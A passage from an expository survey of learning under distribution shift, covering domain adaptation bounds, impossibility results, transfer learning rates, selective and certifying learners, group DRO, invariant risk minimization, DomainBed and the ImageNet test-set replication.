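At the traffic lights, the rule "high means somebody" has an error of 2 percent under the training distribution. When the cycle lane opens, the share of high readings falls from 48 to 40 percent, so D is 8 percentage points. No other rule based on the reading has a smaller sum of errors under the two distributions, so λ is 2 + 20, or 22 percent. The bound is 2 + 8 + 22, or 32 percent, and the true deployment error is 20 percent.

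Engineers can estimate the first term from labelled training examples and D from unlabelled inputs. They could not do this with the most obvious measure of difference, the largest gap in probability over all possible events, because no finite sample is enough to estimate it for arbitrary distributions. D counts only events in which two hypotheses disagree, and if the class has a finite VC dimension, the frequencies of all these events approach their probabilities together, much as in the theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis. With VC dimension d and m unlabelled cases from each distribution, the 2010 bound includes an allowance for sampling error of

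4·√((2d·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m).

For the rules "at most a" and δ = 0.01, this adds about 20 percentage points when m is 10,000 and 2.3 points when m is a million. People can estimate the divergence, like importance weights, with a classifier that tells the two sets of inputs apart. Finding the best such classifier is intractable for most reasonable classes, so Ben-David and colleagues used approximations.

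Nobody can estimate λ this way, because it includes an error in deployment, which requires deployment labels to measure. Suppose the traffic engineers assumed that their rule was still wrong on only 2 percent of cases in deployment. They would set λ at 4 percent and calculate a bound of 14 percent, which is below the true error of 20 percent. In the verifiers' form "E implies S", E now consists of the assumption that λ is small and the assumption, which the article still makes, that the cases within each distribution are i.i.d.

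A small λ is often plausible. Users mostly agree on what spam is, and a word that is a noun in a news article is usually a noun in a medical report. Unlike covariate shift, assuming a small λ allows some labels to change and requires the class to contain a rule that works on both distributions.

The bound seems to suggest describing the inputs in a way that makes training and deployment look alike. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, a set of slides by Ben-David (2012), gives the example of a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. The program describes each word by its correlations with determiners, prepositions and other common words, which play similar roles in many kinds of text. If the new description reduces D and the training error stays low, two of the bound's three terms are small.

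The third term, λ, may grow, however. Suppose half the training inputs are 1, with the label yes, and half are 2, with the label no. In deployment, half are 3, with the label no, and half are 4, with the label yes. A network that merges 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 makes the two input distributions identical. A rule based on the merged inputs can fit the training data perfectly, but it is then wrong on every deployment case. λ is zero for a class that can treat all four inputs separately. Merging them raises it to 100 percent, and nothing in the available data would reveal the increase.

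### Two worlds with the same data

Even a cleverer learner would need some premise about deployment labels, so the need for one does not come from a weak bound. A simple case shows why. Suppose a region of inputs has no training cases but makes up 30 percent of deployment. Every case in the region is labeled yes in world A and no in world B, and the worlds are otherwise the same.

The labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment cases have the same distribution in both worlds, so the learner cannot tell the worlds apart. Suppose its hypothesis answers yes on part of the region, containing a fraction a of all deployment cases, and no on the rest, containing 0.3 − a. Its error is then at least 0.3 − a in world A and at least a in world B. These bounds add up to 0.3, so the error is at least 0.15 in one of the worlds, however much data of this kind the learner receives. If the learner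 makes random choices, the same bound applies to its average error.

This case also shows how the choice of a class can hide an assumption. Suppose the class has two hypotheses that are both always right outside the region, but inside it one answers yes and the other answers no. They never disagree in training and disagree on 30 percent of deployment cases, so D is 30 points. In each world one of them is always right, so λ is zero. Now suppose the engineers drop the hypothesis that answers no. D falls to zero because only one hypothesis is left, but in world B λ rises to 30 percent. The engineers no longer see a large D that would warn them of the problem, and they must instead assume that λ is small, which they cannot check.

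Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved much stronger results of this kind. They considered three premises: the inputs are similar (D is small), λ is small, and covariate shift holds. By the bound above, the first two together are enough for learning. They proved that covariate shift cannot replace either one. With such a replacement, for every learner and all sample sizes, there is a labelling for which the learner's error is at least 50 percent with probability at least one half.

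The proof for covariate shift with similar inputs uses points on a line. Suppose the training inputs are odd multiples of 0.001 between 0 and 1, all labeled no, and the deployment inputs are even multiples. The hypotheses are rules of the form "at most a". Two of these rules disagree on an interval, and every interval contains nearly equal shares of the odd and even points, so D is only about 0.2 percentage points. Suppose the even points are all labeled no in one world and all labeled yes in another. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no input occurs in both training and deployment. The learner's error rates in the two worlds add up to 100 percent, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

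Expecting labels not to alternate like this requires an additional assumption, that nearby inputs usually have the same label, which covariate shift does not include. When inputs have many variables, the training and deployment samples may have no inputs in common, and covariate shift then places no constraint on the labels in the deployment sample. The example does not require a complete lack of overlap, since Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that giving each missing input a tiny probability in training would not change the result.

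They also found two problems that look the same to a learner but need opposite treatment. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with labels that are yes below 0.7, no from 0.7 to 0.9, and yes above 0.9. All the deployment inputs lie above 0.9, and the hypotheses have the form "yes below a". Without weights, the best choice of a is 0.7, which is wrong on 10 percent of training cases and predicts no throughout deployment. With weights that match the deployment inputs, only training examples above 0.9 count, so a moves to 1 and the prediction in deployment is always yes. Weighting therefore reduces the deployment error from 100 percent to zero if the deployment labels are yes, but raises it from zero to 100 percent if they are no. The covariate shift assumption is false in the second case, but a learner could not detect this without deployment labels.

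### When training covers every deployment case

In those examples, training had few or no cases where deployment had many. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, studied the case where every deployment input also occurs in training and no importance weight is greater than 2. They also assumed covariate shift and that all deployment cases have the same label, so the learner only has to find out whether that label is yes or no, which a single labelled deployment case would reveal.

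Without one, the task can be extremely hard. Suppose there are n possible inputs, a random half labelled yes and the rest labelled no. Training examples come from all n inputs, but deployment cases come from only one of the halves. The labelled examples show which half some inputs belong to, and the unlabelled deployment cases show some members of the half in use, but the learner can connect the two only through an input that appears in both samples. An overlap becomes likely only when the sample sizes reach about the square root of n, for the same reason that 23 people are enough for a better than even chance of a shared birthday.

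Urner (2013), in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, gives the theorem in full. If ε + δ is at most 1/4, no learner can succeed unless the two samples together contain at least √(n·ln 2) − 1 cases. This minimum is 852 cases for the 20 yes-or-no variables of the lion example and about 940 trillion for 100 variables.

This is consistent with the earlier inequality, which limits a rule's deployment error to double its error under the training distribution when no weight exceeds 2. The inequality helps only if the learner can find a rule with low error under the training distribution. Here the training labels follow a random division of the inputs, and the learner has no small class of hypotheses that contains that division. It knows only that the deployment labels are all the same. If it knew a class of finite VC dimension containing a perfect rule for the training distribution, it could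 learn that rule and would need no deployment data.

The task would also be easy if the importance weights were known, since every training example with a weight of 2 would have the right label. Estimating the weights for arbitrary distributions must therefore require very large samples too. The guarantee by Cortes and colleagues avoids this difficulty by assuming the weights are known.

Smooth labels help, but learning can still require many cases. If the inputs are points with 20 coordinates between 0 and 1, and any two inputs with different labels must be at least a third of a unit apart, Urner's lower bound is still about 870,000 cases. In the same work, Ben-David and Urner describe settings in which nearly all of these cases can be unlabelled ones from deployment, which often cost much less than labelled ones.

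All these theorems concern the worst case, but people often have some idea of which world they are in. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* therefore treats the two distributions and the correct rule as random draws from a known prior distribution. It proposes to measure difficulty by how uncertain the deployment labels remain after the learner has seen all its data, and proves that this uncertainty sets a lower limit on every learner's error. For example, if world A is nine times as probable as world B, a learner that bets on A has an average error of 3 percent rather than 15 percent. The learner must get these odds from a source other than the two samples.

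### What a few deployment labels buy

In the two-world example, one labelled case from the region would be enough. Even if engineers randomly choose which deployment cases to label, a sample of 13 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one from a region that makes up 30 percent of deployment.

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, worked out what such labels are worth in general. They measure a hypothesis by its excess error, which is its error minus that of the best hypothesis in the class. They relate the two distributions by a number ρ, the transfer exponent, and a constant C such that every hypothesis satisfies

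(excess error in deployment)^ρ ≤ C × (excess error in training).

If C is 1 and a hypothesis has an excess error of 1 percent in training, its excess error in deployment is at most 1 percent when ρ is 1 and at most 10 percent when ρ is 2. When ρ is 2 and both distributions are equally noisy, n training examples are about as useful as √n deployment examples, so 10,000 labels from training are about as useful as 100 from deployment, ignoring constants.

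Hanneke and Kpotufe proved that combining the samples gains surprisingly little. Apart from constants and logarithms, the best possible rate is the one the learner could achieve with the more useful sample alone. Nobody knows which sample that is, because ρ is unknown. Their method gets around this by keeping every hypothesis that performs statistically close to the best on the deployment examples, then choosing the one among these with the fewest mistakes on the training examples. It achieves the best rate without estimating ρ. If the training data are completely misleading, it still does about as well as the deployment examples alone allow.

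Their measure also shows that D can be much too pessimistic. Suppose the correct rule is "at most 0.5", training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and deployment inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The interval from 0 to 1 contains half of the training inputs and all of the deployment inputs, so D is 50 percentage points however many examples there are. But every hypothesis's deployment error is at most twice its error on the training distribution, so ρ is 1 and a learner with enough training examples will have a very low deployment error. D also stays the same when the two distributions are swapped, whereas learning often transfers better in one direction than the other. In this example, inputs from 0 to 1 would not help a learner find a threshold at 1.5.

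*A More Unified Theory of Transfer Learning* (2024) replaces the exponent with a more general function, which gives the largest excess error in deployment among hypotheses whose excess error in training is at most a given level. In the two-world case with both hypotheses in the class, the function equals 30 percent even when that level is zero.

Deployment labels can be slow or laborious to collect. Hand's bank had to wait two years for them, and at the junction somebody would have to stand by the road and count cyclists. Hanneke and Kpotufe therefore also give a procedure for deciding when training examples are enough. It takes the hypotheses that fit the training examples nearly as well as the best one, and checks how often any of them disagrees with the best one on unlabelled deployment inputs. If they hardly ever disagree, the choice between them makes little difference and the procedure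 stops. The procedure requires the same hypothesis to be best on both the training and deployment distributions.

### Learners that may decline

Another approach is to let the learner decline to answer. In 2020, Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser introduced PQ learning, in which the learner outputs a hypothesis and a selector that accepts or rejects each case. The selector may reject at most a share ε of cases from the training distribution. In deployment, the probability that the selector accepts a case that the hypothesis gets wrong must also be at most ε. In the two-world example, a learner can reject the whole region and answer the other 70 percent of cases.

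The guarantee holds for any deployment inputs, but it does not limit how many of them the learner rejects. A warning system that left the moon's echo unclassified would have been better at Thule, as long as the officers knew how to respond to an unclassified signal. The original algorithm also needs a routine that finds the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on any set of examples, a problem that is NP-hard even for very simple classes.

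In the model of Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, the learner decides about deployment as a whole. It inspects labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs, then either rejects or accepts and outputs a hypothesis. The learner must have two properties, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Soundness: if it accepts, the hypothesis has a deployment error of at most ε.
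- Completeness: if the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

Without completeness, a learner could satisfy soundness by always rejecting.

The simplest test uses the hypotheses that the training examples have not ruled out. Suppose each hypothesis labels an input positive if it is at most some threshold a, and the examples show that a lies between 0.49 and 0.51. All the remaining hypotheses agree outside that interval, so the learner only has to count how many deployment inputs fall inside it. If 1 percent do, any remaining hypothesis is wrong on at most about 1 percent of deployment inputs. If 30 percent do, the learner rejects. The deployment distribution can otherwise differ from the training distribution in any way.

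For more complicated classes, Klivans and colleagues calculate the average in deployment of every product of up to k variables, and reject if any of these differs much from its value under the training distribution. If they all match, two polynomials of low enough degree that are close on training inputs are also close on deployment inputs, because the square of their difference is a polynomial whose average depends only on the averages already checked. The method therefore works for classes whose hypotheses lie between two such polynomials that are close together. With 100 variables and products of up to four, it compares about 4.6 million averages. Checking whether the distributions are identical would take a number of samples exponential in the number of variables.

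Neither test uses deployment labels. The basic guarantee assumes that one rule in the class correctly labels every case in both training and deployment. If people's idea of spam were reversed while the messages stayed the same, completeness would require the learner to accept, and its hypothesis would be wrong on nearly every message. If no rule is perfect, the guarantee weakens to an error of at most a constant times λ, plus ε, and Klivans and colleagues proved that the error guarantee of any learner of this kind must depend on λ. Their certificate replaces the assumption that D is small with a check, but it still relies on the assumption about λ.

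It can also require more computation than ordinary learning. Most of their algorithms require the training inputs to follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction, so the guarantee is no longer distribution-free. For half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin, the running time is polynomial in the number of variables. For convex sets, every certifying learner needs time exponential in the number of variables, while ordinary learning needs only an exponent that grows roughly as the square root of that number. Unlike an ordinary learner, a certifying learner has no fresh labelled examples from deployment on which to check its hypothesis. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extended the approach to neural networks, with running times that match the best known for ordinary learning when the training distribution is bounded.

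### Half-spaces, queries and noise

In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (May 2026), Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved that when the training distribution can be anything, an efficient learner that may reject all of deployment can be turned into an efficient learner that may reject single cases, and vice versa. This holds even though rejecting all of deployment seems a much cruder response.

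A learner that can reject single cases was already known to yield one that accepts or rejects the whole deployment sample. The converse starts from a certifying learner and builds a selector. If the certifying learner accepts, its hypothesis is good enough, and the selector can accept every case. If it rejects, it has detected a difference between the training and deployment samples, which yields a test that does slightly better than chance at telling which of the two a single case came from. The selector combines many such tests to divide the inputs into regions. Where nearly all the cases come from deployment, it rejects them. Where nearly all come from training, any answer will do, because deployment cases there are rare. In the remaining regions the certifying learner accepts, and the selector uses its hypotheses.

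Half-spaces are among the simplest classes in learning theory, but earlier work had shown that PQ learning of half-spaces under arbitrary distributions is at least as hard as ordinary learning of DNF formulas (rules such as "A and B, or C and not D"). Researchers have looked for an efficient way to learn DNF formulas since the 1980s. Because of the equivalence, the hardness result also applies to certification. Unless DNF formulas can be learned efficiently, efficient certification of half-spaces requires assumptions about the training distribution.

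Klivans, Patel and colleagues also avoid this problem by letting the learner ask for the labels of inputs it chooses, as Valiant's learner could with its oracle, before it sees any deployment cases. The learner uses these queries to locate the boundary of a half-space very precisely, then accepts the cases that are clearly on one side. It transforms the remaining inputs to move many of them away from the boundary and repeats the process. This method is efficient for every training and deployment distribution, but it still assumes that the correct rule is a half-space and stays the same. It also requires someone who can label inputs that may never have occurred.

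The second paper of that month, *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026), keeps the assumptions about the training distribution and gives faster algorithms. The learner first fits a hypothesis to the training examples. It then searches for groups of inputs that are much more common in deployment than in training, treating the inputs the hypothesis labels positive separately from those it labels negative. The selector rejects each group found. For rules that combine a fixed number of half-spaces, this gave the first efficient PQ learner under a broad family of bell-like training distributions. For DNF formulas with uniformly distributed training inputs, it nearly closed the gap with ordinary learning.

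Their guarantee also shows how much imperfect labels cost. Let η be the largest share of training cases that the selector may reject. Split λ into λ₁, the best joint hypothesis's error in training, and λ₂, its error in deployment. The probability of accepting a deployment case and getting it wrong is then at most

λ₂ + (λ₁ + lowest training-distribution error in the class)/η + ε.

If all three errors are 1 percent and η is 10 percent, this comes to 21 percent plus ε. Part of that is unavoidable, since Goldwasser and colleagues found simple examples in which either the error or the rejection rate must be at least on the order of √λ₁, which is 10 percent here. Engineers can reduce the second term, but not λ₂, by letting the selector reject more cases, and they need deployment labels to find out how large λ₂ is.

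## Training on several environments and testing on new data (2016 to 2026)

The creators of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, shuffled it so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues thought shuffling discarded useful information, because differences between writers show which features of a digit are stable and which are one person's habit. They wrote in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) that shuffling is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". They also repeated Zoubin Ghahramani's remark that the i.i.d. assumption is "the big lie in machine learning".

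Some researchers proposed keeping the data in separate environments, such as hospitals, cities or years, and using the differences between them to prepare for a new one. This problem, called domain generalization, is harder than domain adaptation because the learner has no cases from deployment, not even unlabelled ones. Methods must therefore rely on an assumption about how new environments will resemble old ones. Some researchers assume that the deployment distribution belongs to a specified set, while others assume that some relation between inputs and labels is the same in every environment.

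### The worst case in a stated set

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the single training distribution with a set 𝒬 of distributions that the system might meet. It chooses the hypothesis h that minimizes

max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[L(h, z)],

where E_Q[L(h, z)] is the average loss of h on cases z drawn from Q. A limit on the worst error in the set is also a limit on all the others. If 𝒬 contains only the training distribution, the method reduces to plain training, which minimizes the average loss on the training examples.

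The difficulty is in choosing 𝒬. A very large set contains implausible distributions, and the learner gives up accuracy to guard against them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore divided the training examples into groups and let 𝒬 contain every mixture of those groups. The error under a mixture is a weighted average of the group errors, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. The learner therefore only has to minimize

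max over groups g of E_g[L(h, z)].

At the traffic lights, the natural groups are empty roads, cars and bicycles. An empty road and a bicycle both give a low reading, so a rule can do better on one only by doing worse on the other. The rule with the lowest worst-group error tosses a coin whenever the reading is low. It is wrong on half the bicycles, while the old rule is wrong on all of them, but it is also wrong on half the empty roads. Its total error is 26 percent before the cycle lane opens and 30 percent afterwards, compared with 2 and 20 percent for the old rule. The coin toss protects against a road that carries only bicycles, which is an unlikely case.

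The method is more useful when the inputs contain enough information to classify every group correctly. Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land, so a network could do well by judging mostly from the background. In a second task, networks had to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men. In a third, they had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" were common in the contradictions, so a network could rely on them instead of comparing the sentences.

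| Task | Plain training, all cases | Plain training, worst group | Group DRO, all cases | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

The figures for group DRO come from networks whose training stopped early. When Sagawa and colleagues did not stop training early, group DRO raised the worst-group accuracy to 76.9 percent for birds and barely changed it on the other two tasks. As with importance weights, the objective has little effect once a large network fits every training example. Stopping early, or adding a strong penalty on large parameters, prevents a perfect fit, so the objective affects which groups the network fits best. With early stopping, plain training fit the small groups poorly, and its worst-group accuracy for birds fell to 6.7 percent.

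To use group DRO, someone has to know the misleading feature in advance and record it for every training example. The guarantee also holds only if each group has the same distribution in deployment as in training. It covers a change in how many waterbirds appear on land, but a photo of a duck in a car park may not resemble anything in the four groups.

### Relations that hold in every environment

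Schölkopf (2019), in *Causality for Machine Learning*, attributed the successes of machine learning to large data sets, flexible models, fast computers and the often overlooked fact that the problems were i.i.d. or researchers had made them so. He gave the example of a web shop that recommends a laptop to someone looking for a laptop rucksack. The two purchases are associated in the shop's records, and the statistical association is the same in both directions, but people want the rucksack because they own the laptop. Recommending a product is an intervention, so what customers do next does not follow the distribution in the records.

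Causal models describe interventions by splitting the joint distribution into one factor for each variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = product over i of P(xᵢ given the direct causes of xᵢ).

An intervention replaces one or more factors and leaves the others unchanged. If nobody intervenes on the label, its distribution given its direct causes stays the same, whatever happens to the other variables. A rule that uses only those causes should therefore keep working. This resembles covariate shift, except that the learner has to discover which inputs to condition on so that the label's distribution stays the same.

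Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen turned this into a method called invariant causal prediction in 2016. The method assumes that the environments result from interventions that don't change the mechanism that produces the label, as Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski explain in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). For each subset of the inputs it tries, it fits a regression in every environment and checks whether the prediction errors have the same distribution in all environments.

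An example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows the advantages and disadvantages of a rule based only on direct causes. To give their variables names, suppose that rainfall R determines a river's level Y and that a gauge measures the level. All quantities are deviations from their averages.

- R varies at random with variance v.
- Y = R + noise with variance v.
- The gauge reading is G = Y + noise with variance 1.

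In one environment v is 10, and in another it is 20. The best prediction from both rainfall (R) and the gauge (G) is 0.09R + 0.91G in the first environment and 0.05R + 0.95G in the second. The best prediction from rainfall alone is R in both. Only the rainfall rule is invariant, but its average squared error is 10 in the first and 20 in the second, while the rules that use the gauge have errors below 1.

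If the gauge sticks at 100, the first of the two-input rules predicts a level of about 91, although the true level is nearly always between −9 and 9. The rainfall rule ignores the gauge, so it is unaffected. Whether to ignore a good gauge depends on how likely it is to break, which cannot be determined from data from two places with working gauges.

DRO over these two environments would not find the rainfall rule. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, minimizing the worst error across the training environments amounts to minimizing some weighted average of their errors, and every such average favours the gauge. They wanted a rule that works across all environments that interventions could produce, including hypothetical ones. (They mention switching off the Sun.)

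Invariant causal prediction would not find the rainfall rule either. It requires the prediction errors to have the same distribution in every environment, and the errors of the rainfall rule have a variance of 10 in one and 20 in the other. It also has to search through subsets of variables, whose number doubles with each variable added, and it makes little sense to ask which pixels of a photograph cause its label. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) therefore requires only that the best prediction rule be the same in every environment, and it learns its own variables. A representation Φ turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. The method solves

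minimize the sum over environments e of R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best classifier for Φ in every e,

where R_e is the average loss in environment e. The condition is hard to compute exactly. The practical version multiplies the network's output by a number fixed at 1, and penalizes the squared slope of the loss as that number changes. If scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the network pays a penalty.

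### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on digits from MNIST. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then reversed a random quarter of the labels. Next they coloured each image red or green according to its label, but made exceptions more often in some environments than in others.

| Environment | Correct when judging by shape | Correct when judging by colour |
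|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 75% | 80% |
| Second training environment | 75% | 90% |
| Test environment | 75% | 10% |

Colour predicts the label correctly for 85 percent of the pooled training data, so a network trained in the ordinary way relies on it. That network classified 87.4 percent of training images correctly, but only 17.1 percent of test images. IRM scored 70.8 percent in training and 66.9 percent on the test. A network that saw only grey images scored 73 percent on the test.

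The invariance condition excludes colour because its relationship to the label differs between the training environments. A classifier that uses only colour should assign the matching label a probability of 80 percent in the first environment and 90 percent in the second, so no single colour-based classifier is best in both. For shape, the right probability is 75 percent in every environment. If colour had been right 80 percent of the time in both training environments, it would have met IRM's invariance condition.

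Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that IRM can need many environments. In their model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation varies for d other features. If the features combine linearly, IRM finds the best invariant rule when there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, its solution relies on the unstable features, even with unlimited data from each environment. For example, if 100 features relate to the label differently across hospitals, IRM needs data from at least 101 hospitals.

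Their result for non-linear models is worse. They constructed a predictor that almost satisfies IRM's penalized objective and behaves like the best invariant rule on nearly all training cases. In an environment sufficiently far from the training environments, it gives the same answers as a plainly trained predictor on nearly every case, and its accuracy is close to zero if the unstable correlations reverse. IRM's penalty is computed only from training examples, so it does not measure what a predictor does elsewhere. The same difficulty underlies the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation. The theorem proves that such predictors exist but does not show that training usually finds them. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also reported failures in practice, most clearly on versions of the coloured digits where colour was the stable feature.

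The causal approach still has supporters. Beretta (*Towards Realistic Models of Change*, 2026) presents causal models as a way to go beyond the i.i.d. assumption but acknowledges that they need increasingly strong assumptions, many of which nobody can test directly.

### Comparison with plain training

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalization, but had tested them on different data with different networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test called DomainBed. They compared plain training with eight other methods, including IRM, which they had both worked on, and group DRO. They used seven collections of images, which included photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. In each test, they held out one environment and trained on the rest. They trained 45,900 neural networks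 in total.

With each method's settings chosen on held-out images from the training environments, plain training correctly classified 67.0 percent of images from hidden environments, averaged over the seven collections. The other methods scored between 65.5 and 67.2 percent. No method beat plain training by more than one point on average, whichever way the settings were chosen.

Choosing the settings turned out to be a large part of the problem. Someone has to decide, for example, how strong IRM's penalty should be. Normally people would compare versions on held-out examples from the deployment distribution, but domain generalization assumes there are none. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three substitutes, with these results on the coloured digits, averaged over the three environments:

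| Images used to choose the settings | Plain training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the hidden environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM had a clear advantage only when its settings were chosen using labelled images from the test environment, which it was supposed never to have seen. Comparing versions on the training environments favours the one that relies most on colour. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) later listed results for 14 existing methods, which all scored between 20 and 28 percent in the environment with reversed colours. Its own method reached 59.9 percent.

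Group DRO's average of 65.5 percent is compatible with the results of Sagawa and colleagues, who tested on groups that were present in training and had identified the misleading feature beforehand. DomainBed instead hides the test environment completely and uses whatever environments the collections have.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credited the strength of plain training partly to larger networks and partly to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. If the copies vary in colour, a network learns not to depend on colour. People choose the alterations, so augmentation too relies on their judgement about what will change. Plain training was still right only 47 percent of the time on wildlife photographs from environments not used in training.

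They also doubted whether some of the tasks were sensible, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could collect and label a few for training. In their view, plain training assumes the distribution stays the same, each competing method assumes some other invariance, and none of these assumptions can be tested in advance.

### Rebuilding ImageNet's test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to keep the distribution the same in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, whereas DomainBed changes it on purpose. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had been the main benchmark for image recognition for almost a decade. The team followed the original procedure to collect 10,000 new test images. They took candidates uploaded to the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, in a similar period, and hired workers through the same online marketplace to pick out those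 that showed a given object. They also made 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations. Chance could account for only about one point with 10,000 images. The second was overfitting to the test set. Researchers had used the old images for years to decide which models to keep, so the models were no longer independent of them. In that case, recent models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, the results lay close to a straight line:

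new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

Each additional point on the old test corresponded to 1.11 additional points on the new one, and the ranking of the models barely changed. That left a difference between the two distributions as the remaining explanation.

Recht and colleagues traced the likely source of the accuracy loss to selection frequency, the share of workers who pick an image as an example of its class. They had matched the new set to the original on this measure, and accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points. When they instead took only images with a selection frequency of at least 70 percent, the average loss was 3.2 points. With the ten most frequently selected images in each class, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs from the same pool. Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution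 is hard to define and the models are sensitive to it, which casts doubt on whether the i.i.d. framework can produce reliable classifiers.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to the matching. They compared it to sorting coins. Suppose one pile holds two-headed coins, another holds fair coins, and someone tosses every coin ten times. About one fair coin in 1,000 will land heads all ten times. Those coins have the same record as the two-headed ones, but about half of them will land tails on the next toss.

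Selection frequencies are noisy, since Recht and colleagues had only about ten workers judge each image. The Flickr pool contained more poor images than ImageNet did, because ImageNet's makers had already removed many of them. A Flickr image was therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same high selection frequency to be a poor image that scored well by chance. In a simplified model with illustrative settings, Engstrom and colleagues showed that matching on n judgements per image leaves a share 4/(n + 4) of the new set distributed like the unfiltered pool, which is 29 percent for ten judgements.

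They then had 40 workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for the original images and 80.7 percent for the replacements, so the new set was harder. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

This correction makes the models look less fragile, but it does not support the premise of a single distribution. A careful team used the original instructions, the same source of photographs and the same labour market, and still sampled from a different distribution. Their measurements did not reveal the difference because they had used those measurements to select the images.

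### Accuracy on old and new data

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues looked for the same regularity elsewhere and found that accuracy on familiar data closely predicted accuracy on shifted data for many kinds of model, amounts of training data and lengths of training. Some of their tests, including those on satellite images and wildlife photographs, came from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice. The relation was weaker for tissue samples and for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10.

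According to *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Miller, 2022), the evidence eventually covered more than 100,000 models and 60 shifts. It included results on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test based on Wikipedia. Models tested on new questions made by the same procedure showed no sign of overfitting to the old ones, but all of them were less accurate when the passages came from other kinds of text. Miller conjectured that the lines reflect properties of the benchmarks themselves, and that better algorithms alone are unlikely to remove the drops in accuracy.

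Recht and colleagues had offered a simple model of how a line could arise. Give each image a difficulty t and each classifier a skill s, and suppose the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. If difficulties follow a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ², the accuracy on the whole test set is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

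Suppose σ is 1 on both tests, while the average difficulty rises from 0 on the old test to 0.5 on the new one. The accuracy of a classifier with a skill of 1 falls from 76 to 64 percent, and that of a classifier with a skill of 2 falls from 92 to 86 percent. The order stays the same and the better classifier loses less accuracy, as in the ImageNet results. If we apply the inverse of Φ to each classifier's two accuracies and plot one against the other, the points for all classifiers lie exactly on a line. The model assumes that the same images are difficult for all classifiers.

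The coloured digits break that assumption, because a network that relies more on colour does better in training and worse on the test. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can also make the correlation negative, presumably because a model can fit wrong labels only by using features unrelated to the correct labels, and those features may change.

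Where the line holds, it helps people choose between models, because the model that does better on the old test usually does better on the new one. To predict the error rate in deployment, they also need the line's slope and position, which they estimate from labelled deployment cases.

### Models trained on data from across the internet

The ImageNet line describes models trained on ImageNet. In 2021, OpenAI tested CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and captions from the internet without using ImageNet's training labels. CLIP scored 76.2 percent on the original test, the same as an older network, ResNet-101. For this score, the line predicts 64.4 percent on the new test set of Recht and colleagues. ResNet-101 scored 64.3 percent and CLIP 70.1. On sketches of the same objects, ResNet-101 scored 25.2 percent and CLIP 60.2. DomainBed had found almost no gain from different algorithms,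 but a different source of training data moved CLIP well above the line.

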